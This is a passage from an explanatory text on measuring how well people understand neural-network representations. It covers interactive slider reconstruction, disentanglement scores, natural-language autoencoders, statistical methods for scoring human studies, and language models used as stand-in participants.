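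Intruder detection is most useful alongside a test of descriptions. If people can find the intruder but can't predict activations from the description, the examples share something that is missing from the description, and rewriting it may help. If people fail at both, the researcher should consider whether the unit has several meanings before rewriting the description.

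## Testing a whole representation at once

A person who can predict each unit in a representation separately may still be unable to predict what the units do together. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested this with a language model as the simulator. They trained a second network to imitate one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using 32,768 latents, only 32 of which are active at a time. They gave the simulator a one-sentence description of each latent and had it predict the latent's activation. They then fed these predictions into Pythia in place of the true activations and measured how well Pythia could still predict the next token.

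Pythia did about as badly as it did with the second network's output replaced by zeros. The main problem was false alarms. A simulator that recognises 99 per cent of the inactive latents still marks about 327 of them as active, ten times the number that really are. The simulator in the experiment recognised only about 80 per cent, which means roughly 6,500 false alarms. A statistical correction removed many of these, but also many correct predictions. Better descriptions would help, but even a small error rate would give human simulators many false alarms too.

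### Disentangled representations

The problem is smaller if a representation has only a few dimensions and each has one meaning. A representation is *disentangled* if each dimension corresponds to one of the factors that generated the data. Suppose a set of pictures varies only in the size $s$ and position $p$ of a square. A disentangled representation could be $z_1=s$ and $z_2=p$. An entangled one could be

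$$z_1=s+p,\qquad z_2=s-p.$$

Both versions contain the same information. But in the entangled version, a person has to raise both numbers by the same amount to enlarge the square without moving it.

Researchers usually measure disentanglement with a formula. One common score, DCI, is 1 if each dimension helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if each helps to predict all the factors equally. To calculate it, they need to know the true factors, so they mostly use artificial data. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) points out that real factors such as *age* or *hair color* may span several dimensions. A person who studies the dimensions one at a time could therefore miss them.

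Many training methods add a term to encourage disentanglement, and *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) quotes a description of this term as an "interpretability constraint". But disentanglement scores involve no people, so they can't show that anyone finds a disentangled representation easier to understand.

### Rebuilding a target with sliders

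Ross and colleagues put this to the test in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Their task, *interactive reconstruction*, needs a *generator*, a function $g$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an output $g(z)$, such as a picture. Each question works as follows:

1. The computer draws two lists, $z$ and $z'$, at random.
2. The person sees the current output $x=g(z)$, the target $x'=g(z')$, and one slider for each number in $z$.
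3. As the person moves the sliders, the output changes immediately, and so does a score for how well it matches the target.
4. The question ends when the distance $d(x,x')$ falls to a threshold $\epsilon$ or below. People can skip a question after trying for 30 or 45 seconds, depending on the data.

The task resembles the original form of counterfactual simulation, except that people can try as many changes as they like. Ross and colleagues wanted people to encounter all the dimensions together, partly because research on cognitive load suggests that people understand material by seeing how its parts interact.

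One of their datasets, *Sinelines*, shows why interactions matter. Each example is a curve of 64 points made by adding a straight line to a wave:

$$x_t=z_1t+z_2+z_3\sin(z_4t+z_5)$$

The five numbers are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. This representation is perfectly disentangled, but the frequency slider does nothing when the amplitude is zero. Someone who knows only that $z_4$ means "frequency" therefore can't predict what the slider will do to a particular curve. The distance between two curves is the share of points that differ by more than 0.5:

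$$d(x,x')=\frac{1}{64}\sum_{t=1}^{64}\mathbf{1}\big(|x_t-x'_t|>0.5\big)$$

The threshold was 0.1, so a person had to bring at least 58 of the 64 points close to the target.

### Results for shapes and curves

The other artificial dataset, *dSprites*, consists of simple white shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. For both datasets, Ross and colleagues compared three generators with five sliders each. The *ground-truth* model used the true factors. The *autoencoder* was trained to compress each example into five numbers and rebuild it, but not to make those numbers meaningful. The *variational autoencoder* (VAE) was trained on the same task with a penalty that keeps the numbers close to a standard bell curve, which often partly separates the factors.

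Fifteen people recruited online worked on each dataset. Each person tried all three models in a random order, with five targets per model.

| Model | dSprites: targets completed | dSprites: DCI | Sinelines: targets completed | Sinelines: DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 75% | 1.00 | 83% | 1.00 |
| VAE | 51% | 0.40 | 63% | 0.40 |
| Autoencoder | 15% | 0.14 | 34% | 0.21 |

The ground-truth model was clearly easier than the autoencoder on both datasets. The VAE's middle position is less certain because its differences from the other two did not pass the strict threshold the researchers used to correct for running hundreds of tests.

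The VAE had the same DCI score on both datasets, but people found it much harder on dSprites. They rated its difficulty 6.2 out of 7 on dSprites, close to the autoencoder's 6.9, and 4.1 on Sinelines, close to the ground-truth model's 4.0. Interviews with three people who thought aloud as they worked suggest a reason. On Sinelines, one participant quickly found the sliders for slope and height and had trouble only with the wave. On dSprites, the VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally, so even the shape's position was confusing. Which factors are mixed matters to people too, and DCI measures only how much they are mixed.

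### Results for handwritten digits

*MNIST*, a dataset of handwritten digits, has no known factors, so researchers can't calculate a DCI score for it. Ross and colleagues tested the autoencoder and VAE again, along with three models designed to be more disentangled. InfoGAN is trained to generate images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The β-TCVAE is a VAE with an extra penalty for statistical dependence between dimensions. The semi-supervised model is a β-TCVAE also trained on the digits' labels, so its users could choose the digit with a button and adjust its style with the sliders. Each model had 15 participants, who saw only that model and tried to match seven targets.

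| Model | Style dimensions | Targets completed | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 62% | 5.0 |
| Semi-supervised | 5 and a digit button | 73% | 3.4 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 |
| Semi-supervised | 10 and a digit button | 71% | 4.4 |

The VAE's advantage over the autoencoder nearly disappeared on real data, so a model's performance on artificial data may not predict its performance on real data well. The semi-supervised model did best, but this may be largely because people could choose the digit with a button, and choosing the right digit gets them most of the way to the target.

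The sliders seem to have helped too. In a separate study, ten students thought aloud and labelled the sliders. Several independently labelled the same slider of the semi-supervised model with terms such as "rotation" or "thick". Few could label the autoencoder's sliders, and one of their labels was "791". In the version with ten style sliders, students gave four of them labels such as "nothing" or "ignore", which may explain why doubling the number of sliders hardly lowered the completion rate.

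### Guessing one hidden dimension

For comparison, Ross and colleagues also built a *single-dimension task*, which is closer to the tests of single units. People saw an output and judged whether one hidden number in $z$ was low, medium or high, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They could refer to either examples sorted into those three groups or *traversals*, rows of pictures in which only that number changed.

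| Task | Ground truth | VAE | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, sorted examples | 75% | 76% | 61% |
| dSprites, traversals | 60% | 73% | 56% |
| Sinelines, sorted examples | 65% | 67% | 81% |

In the single-dimension task on Sinelines, people scored 16 points higher on the autoencoder than on the ground-truth model, the reverse of the ranking in the reconstruction task. None of the differences in the single-dimension task passed the strict threshold, so the reversal could be partly chance. But a researcher who ran only this task would have had no reason to prefer the ground-truth model and might have chosen the autoencoder. People's ratings of whether a Sinelines dimension made sense would not have helped the researcher choose, since both models averaged 3.73 out of 5.

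Participants who thought aloud explained how they could do well without understanding. One began by forming hypotheses about the dimensions but found them irrelevant to the answers. Another matched the picture to the most similar group, and a third called this "blind trust" in visual matching. The autoencoder made matching easy because the examples in each group, low or high, were sometimes nearly identical to one another.

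The ground-truth model, on the other hand, contained questions that were hard even for someone who understood it. Phase is an angle, so a value just above 0 produces almost the same curve as one just below $2\pi$. A person who knows exactly what phase means can recognise a medium value but has to guess between low and high. Their expected score is

$$\tfrac13\times1+\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=\tfrac23,$$

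or 67 per cent. Rotation in dSprites has the same problem. Amplitude is also hard to judge when the frequency is low, because a short piece of a slow wave looks like a sloping line.

The comparison between the two tasks isn't entirely fair. Ross and colleagues deliberately gave the single-dimension task features they expected to make it worse, and they judged both tasks by whether the ground-truth model outperformed the other models. A better single-dimension task could leave out angles and use more varied examples, but it would still test the dimensions separately, and people could still answer by matching.

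### Solving the task by trial and error

People can also complete the reconstruction task without understanding the sliders. When the autoencoder's sliders made no sense to them, many participants adjusted one slider at a time until the matching score stopped rising. One said it took so little thought that they could "hold a conversation" while doing it.

Ross and colleagues considered whether trial and error could explain their results. If a generator can produce only a narrow range of pictures, people have fewer possibilities to search and might find the target by luck. But people completed more targets with the semi-supervised model than with the β-TCVAE, even though the semi-supervised model reproduced digits more accurately, which suggests that it had a wider range. People also improved most consistently over successive questions with the ground-truth and semi-supervised models, as expected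 if they were learning what the sliders did.

Even given these arguments, disentangled models could have higher completion rates without anyone understanding them. A person could move one slider at a time to raise the score. In a disentangled space, they can often set a slider correctly and leave it alone, but in an entangled space, moving one slider may undo the progress made with another, so the same strategy takes longer. A researcher could check this explanation by writing a program that uses this strategy and comparing its results with people's.

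A stricter test would hide the output until the person had set every slider, so they would have to predict what the sliders do. People could first practice with visible outputs to have a chance to learn this.

Eight of the ten students said the matching score did not reflect how similar two digits looked to them. A person may therefore understand a slider perfectly and still fail because the score penalises a difference they would ignore.

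### Who remained in the digit study

The averages for handwritten digits include only people who matched at least one of the seven targets. Ross and colleagues added this rule to exclude people who never noticed the buttons or who gave up. It kept 88 per cent of participants for the semi-supervised model with ten style sliders, but only 42 per cent for the autoencoder with ten.

To end up with 15 people for each model, the researchers therefore needed about 17 for the semi-supervised model and 36 for the autoencoder. The people they removed had matched no targets. Counting them would lower the completion rate from 71 to about 63 per cent for the semi-supervised model and from 35 to about 15 per cent for the autoencoder. Removing them made the autoencoder look easier than it was and narrowed the gap between the models from about 48 points to 36.

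Some of those people may have been careless, but careful people also fail when the model is difficult. Using the same practice task for every model would screen people more fairly.

### More sliders and larger spaces

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) extended the task to realistic faces. The researchers asked 138 people to match target faces using one to ten sliders. They removed the matching score because people in the earlier study had sometimes relied on it alone. Each additional slider increased the number of actions by about 19 per cent and made the final match less accurate. The researchers recommend showing at most three to five sliders in products for ordinary users.

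Dang and colleagues also added small preview pictures along each slider. People then needed fewer actions but were not significantly faster or more accurate. The researchers concluded that previews mainly taught people how to use the sliders, not necessarily how to explain them. The study used a single generator, so it measured how much harder extra sliders made the task and did not compare representations. Even the version with ten sliders controlled only the directions in which the generator's internal codes varied most.

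A representation in a modern network may have thousands of dimensions, and most networks have no generator that turns those numbers back into something a person can look at. Researchers could train one, but people might then fail because of the generator's errors. Recent studies of large representations often give people an easier task. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026), which disentangles the representations of models that link images and text, tested groups of 21 to 23 people. In one of its studies, participants saw an image with two lists of five concepts and only had to say which list they preferred.

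Another approach lets programs do the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe all the activations at one point in a network in a few short paragraphs, and another to rebuild them from the text alone. If $h$ is the original list of activations, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average list, the score is

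$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and always giving the average scores 0. The method reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

This avoids the limit on the number of sliders, but it doesn't test whether a person understands the text. The score doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from ordinary summaries and penalised the writer for drifting too far from that style. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description *identifies* the activations. A library code likewise identifies a book without describing its contents.

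Experiments support the distinction. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that reconstruction kept improving with longer training, while the descriptions became less useful for working out when a book was written or which technique a model had used on a maths problem. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked language models to predict whether editing a prompt would change another model's behaviour. The predictors did no better with the descriptions than with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

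## Scoring the answers and deciding how many are needed

When every answer is right or wrong, *accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. If people score 60 per cent without an explanation and 68 per cent with it, the gain is 8 percentage points. That is a small improvement if people had 40 points left to gain, and a large one if they had only 10. *Normalised gain* therefore divides the gain by the room left above the baseline. If $A_0$ is accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ is accuracy with it, then

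$$\text{gain}=A_1-A_0,\qquad \text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

In the example, normalised gain is $0.08/0.40=0.20$, so the explanation removed a fifth of people's mistakes. A value of 1 means it removed all of them, and a negative value means it misled people.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses this formula for its main measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain. Other papers, such as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still report the plain difference.

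A group's normalised gain can depend on whether the scores are averaged before or after calculating it. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014), a guide to testing what students understand, distinguishes the gain of averages from the average of gains. Suppose one person improves from 50 to 75 per cent and another falls from 90 to 80. Their average rises from 70 to 77.5, a normalised gain of 0.25. But their individual normalised gains are 0.5 and −1, which average −0.25. The average of gains is also undefined if anyone has a perfect baseline, because the formula then divides by zero. Averaging the accuracies first, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does, is safer.

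Science teachers have used the formula since 1998, with mixed results. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) examined test scores from 4,551 students and found that the formula favours groups that start with high scores. A 10-point improvement counts as 0.20 for a group that starts at 50 per cent and 0.50 for one that starts at 80. In an earlier study that the paper describes, men appeared to learn more than women by normalised gain but not by any other measure. A simulatability study that compares experts with beginners could have the same problem.

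Their alternative, *Cohen's d*, divides the gain by the standard deviation of people's scores. If the standard deviation is 15 points in both groups, a 10-point improvement gives 0.67 for each. But scores are noisier when people answer only a few questions, so a shorter test produces a smaller $d$ for the same explanation. The simplest safeguard is to publish both accuracies so readers can calculate the measure they prefer.

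### Comparing published scores

The table applies the formulas to the experiments on single units in image networks. Zimmermann and colleagues measured the baseline in the covering experiment. The baseline for the original task is an assumed 50 per cent, which is close to what Borowski and colleagues found when people had no reference images.

| Experiment | References | Baseline | Score | Normalised gain |
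|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering task, online | Synthetic images | 60% | 68% | 0.20 |
| Original task, laboratory | Photographs | 50% | 92% | 0.84 |
| Original task, laboratory | Synthetic images | 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| Original task, online | Photographs | 50% | 84% | 0.68 |
| Original task, online | Synthetic images | 50% | 65% | 0.30 |

The covering task is harder than the original one, and normalising does not correct for that, so the first and third rows do not show that synthetic images became three times less useful. Even on the original task, the figure for synthetic images fell from 0.64 in the laboratory to 0.30 online, with different people and a different selection of units. Comparisons within a single study, such as photographs against synthetic images in the laboratory, are much more reliable.

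The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. If Borowski and colleagues' laboratory participants could score 60 per cent by elimination, as Colin and colleagues' participants did on another network, the scores of 0.84 and 0.64 would fall to 0.80 and 0.55.

The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. This is reasonable for a unit that always has the same activation for a given photograph. But a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated that an ideal predictor of one such model could score at most 0.78.

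Normalised gain needs its own interval because both accuracies are estimates. Zimmermann and colleagues give the scores in the covering experiment as 68 ± 4 and 60 ± 3, with ranges of two standard errors. Combining the two errors gives a normalised gain of 0.20 with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.09 to 0.31. (Using the paper's other figure, 67, instead of 68 would give a gain of 0.175.) If the scores had been 92 and 90 with the same errors, the normalised gain would still be 0.20, but the interval would run from roughly −0.3 to 0.7. The interval is wider with a high baseline because the gain is divided by the small room left for improvement, which magnifies the errors in both scores.

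### The uncertainty of one unit's score

Suppose 30 people each answer one question about a unit and 24 are right. The score is 0.80, but another 30 people would probably give a slightly different one. The *Wilson interval* estimates the range of true success rates that are compatible with the data:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

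Here $\hat p$ is the observed score, $n$ is the number of answers, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With $\hat p=0.80$ and $n=30$, the interval is 0.63 to 0.90. People are clearly doing better than chance, but the unit could be fairly hard or very easy. At least 21 of the 30 answers must be right for the whole interval to lie above 0.5.

The more familiar formula, $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, fails when accuracy is near 0 or 1. If all 30 people are right, it gives an interval from 1 to 1, as if there were no uncertainty. The Wilson interval is 0.89 to 1.

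Borowski and colleagues had only ten answers per unit for each type of reference, and warned that their analysis of single units might be noisy. For their hardest units, four of ten people were right with one type of reference and nine of ten with the other, but even then the confidence intervals overlap (0.17 to 0.69 and 0.60 to 0.98).

Telling two units apart takes far more answers than most people expect. The usual approximation for the number needed per unit is

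$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the study 80 per cent *power*, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| True rates | Answers needed per unit |
|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 79 |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | About 290 |
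| 0.80 and 0.75 | About 1,090 |

With 30 answers each, a study would detect the difference between 0.80 and 0.70 only about 15 per cent of the time.

In the nine-network study, Zimmermann and colleagues chose 30 answers per unit because they accepted a standard deviation of about 0.1 in each unit's score. That is too imprecise to rank units, but they wanted to compare networks, and errors in 84 units largely cancel out in the average. If the units' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 around an average of 0.80, the standard error of the network's average is about 1.3 percentage points. Doubling the answers per unit lowers it to 1.2, while doubling the number of units lowers it to 0.9. Colin and colleagues' pilot also favoured more units over more answers.

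### Answers that are not independent

The formulas for a single unit assume that each answer is a separate piece of evidence. Answers from the same person are not, because some people are more skilled or careful than others. If ten people answer 30 questions each, the study has 300 answers but has sampled only ten levels of skill. Suppose the correlation between any two answers from one person is $\rho=0.1$. The 300 answers are then worth about

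$$\frac{300}{1+(30-1)\times0.1}=77$$

independent ones for estimating how well people in general would do.

Answers about the same unit are also related, since people tend to do well on easy units and badly on hard ones. Asking a thousand people about five units therefore gives excellent evidence about those units but very little about the rest of the network. Answers based on the same photographs can be related too. In the nine-network study, 30 different people answered about each unit, but Zimmermann and colleagues collected three answers for each set of photographs, so one misleading set could produce three mistakes.

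A *mixed-effects model* deals with people and units together. A simple version is

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1E_{i}+a_i+b_j$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ is right about unit $j$, and $E_i$ is 1 if that person saw the explanation and 0 if not. The term $a_i$ is the person's skill, and $b_j$ is how easy the unit is. The model treats both as draws from bell curves and estimates how wide the curves are. $\beta_1$ is the effect of the explanation on the logarithm of the odds. For an average person and unit, $\beta_1=0.35$ would raise accuracy from 60 to 68 per cent.

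The model accounts for variation between people and between units, so it gives a more accurate interval for $\beta_1$ than a calculation that treats every answer as independent. Researchers can also add a term for each set of photographs. If the explanation may help more with some units than with others, they should let its effect vary by unit.

The model also moves extreme scores toward the average. If 29 of 30 people are right about a unit, its raw score is 0.97. But if true rates across units have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.1, part of that score is probably luck, and a better estimate is about 0.91.

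No simple formula gives the sample size for such a model, so researchers simulate the study. They generate data with a plausible effect and realistic differences between people and units, analyse the data, and repeat this many times. The power is the share of simulated studies that detect the effect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a study of whether AI advice changes people's minds, used this method with variation estimated from a pilot of 57 people. In simulations with samples of 100 to 500 people, 300 gave more than 80 per cent power.

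The simulation should use the smallest effect that matters, since a pilot may overestimate the real effect. Before repeating the laboratory experiment online, Zimmermann and colleagues planned for an effect half as large as the original and found that they needed 130 people per group. The difference between photographs and synthetic images was larger online than in the laboratory, but the researchers could not have known that beforehand.

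### Exclusion rules and catch trials

People who click at random pull scores towards 50 per cent. If a tenth of participants guess and the others score 80 per cent, the average is 77 per cent. Removing the guessers is reasonable if the researcher fixes the rules for excluding them in advance, along with the other terms of the study.

For the covering experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues set five rules in advance. Participants had to:

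- get a block of four practice questions entirely right within five attempts
- answer at least two of three catch trials correctly
- choose each side of the screen at least once
- spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions
- finish in between 90 seconds and 15 minutes.

The catch trials alone would have been a weak filter, because someone who guesses has a 50 per cent chance of getting at least two of three right. A guesser also has about a 28 per cent chance of passing the practice rule, and so about a 14 per cent chance of passing both. The rule in the nine-network study, four of five, lets through 19 per cent of guessers.

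Zimmermann and colleagues did not apply the practice rule to the group without reference images, since its practice questions had no obvious answers. They also set shorter minimum times for that group. The stricter filters on the groups with references may have left more capable people in them, which would exaggerate the 8-point gain by an unknown amount. When a rule can't apply to everyone, one solution is to screen people on a separate task before assigning them to groups.

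### Making many comparisons

False alarms add up quickly at the usual threshold of $p<0.05$. Nine networks form 36 pairs, so a researcher should expect about two false alarms if the networks don't differ. With 84 units, there are 3,486 pairs and the expected number of false alarms rises to about 174.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. Ross and colleagues ran 435 tests in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, so their threshold was 0.00011. The autoencoder's surprising lead on curves in the single-dimension task had a $p$-value of 0.003. That would have looked convincing if it were the only test, but one or two results that strong should appear by chance among 435 tests.

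Such a strict threshold can also miss real differences. The *Holm correction*, which Zimmermann and colleagues used for the nine networks, gives the same protection against false alarms while missing fewer real effects. It compares the smallest $p$-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, and stops at the first $p$-value that exceeds its threshold. Running fewer tests helps more than either correction. A researcher can name one main comparison in advance and present the others as suggestions for later studies.

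Picking the best and worst units is also a form of multiple comparison. Suppose all 84 units in a network had a true rate of exactly 0.80. With 30 independent answers each, the top unit would typically score about 29 out of 30 and the bottom one about 18. A paper that presented these two as an "interpretable" and an "uninterpretable" unit would be reporting a difference produced by chance. To check whether such a difference is real, the researcher can collect new answers about the units that stood out.

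### Confidence, speed and agreement

*Confidence ratings* show whether people know when they are right, which matters because a person who recognises a hard case can check it or ask for help. In the nine-network study, when people had photographs, their high-confidence answers were right more often than their low-confidence ones for almost every network. With synthetic images, this held for at most two networks. People who studied synthetic images scored lower and also had little idea which of their answers to trust.

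Participants' confidence can't replace their accuracy as a score. When Zimmermann and colleagues moved the original task online, people shown synthetic images seemed more confident than those in the laboratory but scored much lower.

*Response times* can show whether people are trying and whether a task overloads them. In the covering experiment, people took between about 4 and 9 seconds per question and were slower when they had reference images, which suggests that they were looking at the images. Researchers should analyse times for right answers separately, because quick guesses can make a hard condition look easy. The median is safer than the mean, which a few people who leave the computer can distort.

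Two groups can have the same accuracy while making different mistakes. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Average values in the covering experiment were at most 0.40, so people's choices had something in common but still varied a lot with personal judgement. People's answers agreed more with a strategy based on where humans tend to look than with the other simple strategies tested. This hints that some participants were judging what stood out in the photograph rather than what the unit responded to, which an accuracy score of 67 or 68 per cent could not have shown.

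### A checklist for reading a reported score

The last column applies each question to the score of 68 per cent for synthetic images in the covering experiment.

| Item | What to ask | The score of 68 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What did people predict, and how did the researchers choose the units? | Which of two partly covered photographs activated a channel more, for 18 randomly chosen channels in one network |
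| People | Who were they, and what training did they get? | 50 crowd workers from English-speaking countries, with a few practice questions |
| Baseline | Did the researchers measure it, and what did that group see? | 60 per cent, measured with 50 other people who saw the same test images without references |
| Difficulty | How far apart were the options, and would real cases be harder? | The researchers placed the squares to make the difference in activation as large as possible |
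| Exclusions | Who was left out, and did every group face the same rules? | Five rules set in advance, but the baseline group had no practice rule and shorter minimum times |
| Interval | How uncertain is the score, and does the interval allow for the choice of units as well as people? | About ±4 points, based on differences between people; with only 18 channels, other channels could give a different average |

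## Using language models in place of people

The study of nine image networks needed more than 130,000 human responses. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* puts the cost at $12,000, or about 9 cents each. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had a language model make the predictions instead, and ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. Each setting had 20 test questions, so a prediction cost roughly 1/6,000 as much as a human response. Researchers who rely on people can usually afford to test only a few explanations, often well-known ones, but with a language model they can try hundreds.

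The savings from replacing participants with a program are useful only if the program's scores help predict people's scores. Researchers have tried training a small model on the material participants would see, calculating how similar images look, and prompting a language model to make the predictions participants would make. The evidence for each approach differs in kind and strength.

### Training a program on the participants' material

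*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed simulated evaluations, or *SimEvals*. A researcher trains a small machine-learning model, the *agent*, to answer a study's questions from the same information that participants would get. For forward simulation, each training example pairs an input $x$ and its explanation $E(x,f)$ with the output $f(x)$. The researcher trains a separate agent for each kind of explanation, tests it on new inputs, and then runs a study with people using the kinds of explanation whose agents scored highest.

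Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. For forward simulation, they used Hase and Bansal's results on income records. For each of the other two tasks, they recruited 80 people online, 20 for each kind of explanation. In the counterfactual task, participants judged whether increasing one feature would raise a model's output. In the data-error task, they judged whether the ages of some high earners in a model's training data had been replaced with the average age, 38. The explanations included SHAP, which scores how much each feature contributed to an output, and a GAM, a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

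| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

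The agents in the first two tasks had 16 training examples, about as many as the people had. In the data-error task, each question covered 1,000 records, which people saw as scatter plots.

Whenever one explanation was far better than another for the agent, it was also better for people, but their scores differed. When an agent could detect the data error every time, people were right about two-thirds of the time. Chen and colleagues warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict human accuracy, or trusting small differences between agents.

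LIME ranked first for both people and the agent on forward simulation, but perhaps for different reasons, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Hase and Bansal gave people no explanations of the test inputs, but the agent had them. The agent could therefore estimate the output by adding up LIME's weights, and with 100 training examples it was right every time.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, also trained agents and showed them explanations of the test inputs. They acknowledge that an explanation written in sentences can reveal the answer, but argue that highlighted words add nothing to the text. This seems too optimistic, because the choice of which words to highlight also conveys information. If a film review contains both "charming" and "dreadful" and the explanation highlights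 only "dreadful", the reader can guess that the model's output was negative.

### Measuring how alike images look

For units in image networks, a program can take the forced-choice test directly. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* used LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look, which compares the activations they produce in a separate image network. For each query image $q$, the program finds the most similar of the nine strongly activating references $r_1,\dots,r_9$:

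$$\text{score}(q)=\max_{k=1,\dots,9}\operatorname{sim}(q,r_k)$$

The program then chooses the query with the higher score. Its agreement with the choices of people in the nine-network study reached 0.71 for units in the early layers of ResNet-50 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and was worse for later layers. Early units tend to respond to colours and textures, and pictures that share a texture score as similar on almost any measure. A later unit may respond to dogs, and a greyhound on a beach does not look much like a pug on a sofa unless one recognises both as dogs. The program also ignores the weakly activating references, so it can't find the answer by elimination as some people do.

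Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed a successor called the Machine Interpretability Score. They report that it correlates well with the human scores. According to the project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, it also reproduces people's ranking of the networks, which is an easier test than ranking units. According to the abstract of the workshop version, they also ran a new experiment with people to test the score's predictions. That is stronger evidence than a correlation with responses collected earlier, since a researcher can adjust a measure until it fits old data.

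One reason to want such a score is to use it in training. Zimmermann and colleagues released their human responses partly so that others could model human judgements and then optimise networks to be more interpretable. No correlation has tested whether the score would still track human judgements in a network optimised for it. Training might produce units whose top images score as similar but which are no easier for people to predict. Checking for this requires new human data on the optimised network.

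### Prompting a language model

A prompted language model needs no training for the task and can be given the same instructions as a person. ConSim used a language model to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. The explanations described the classifier's learned representation in terms of *concepts*, which are directions in its activations found by a method such as a sparse autoencoder. Each concept came with a label or the words that activated it most.

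The prompt first described the task and, in some versions, listed the concepts that mattered for each class. It then gave 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output. Finally, the language model predicted the outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. The classifier had misclassified half of the 40 texts.

Scores on film reviews and biographies are not comparable, so Poché and colleagues compared the methods in pairs, counting each setting as a vote for the method with the higher score. They then ranked the methods by how many rivals they beat overall. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activations as sums of parts, came first. Poché and colleagues describe language models as an approximation that can justify a later study with people, and they cite earlier work by De Bona and colleagues as evidence that language models and people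 agree. But that evidence may not carry over to ConSim's tasks, which also turned out to have a problem.

### Solving the task instead of simulating the classifier

In September 2026, a team that included two of ConSim's creators published a replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. It reproduced the broad ranking of methods with different classifiers and a different language model, Qwen-3.5-9B. It also found that the explanations hardly mattered when the class names were visible.

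The clearest sign was the score of a prompt that contained only the task description and the class names. The language model saw no examples of the classifier's outputs and no explanation, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. On this balanced set, always giving the correct label would score 0.5. If the simulator matched all of the classifier's correct outputs and a share $a$ of its mistakes, its score would be

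$$0.5\times1+0.5\times a,$$

so a score of 0.7 requires it to match at least 40 per cent of the mistakes. It could do this without any information about the classifier if both found the same texts misleading. A surgeon's biography that never mentions an operation may look like a physician's to any reader, including a person. (Some of the supposed mistakes may also be errors in the dataset's own labels.)

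On one set of film reviews, the simulators gave the true label almost every time, whatever else was in the prompt. The same behavior produced high scores on some datasets and chance-level scores on others, and neither kind of score measured understanding of the classifier.

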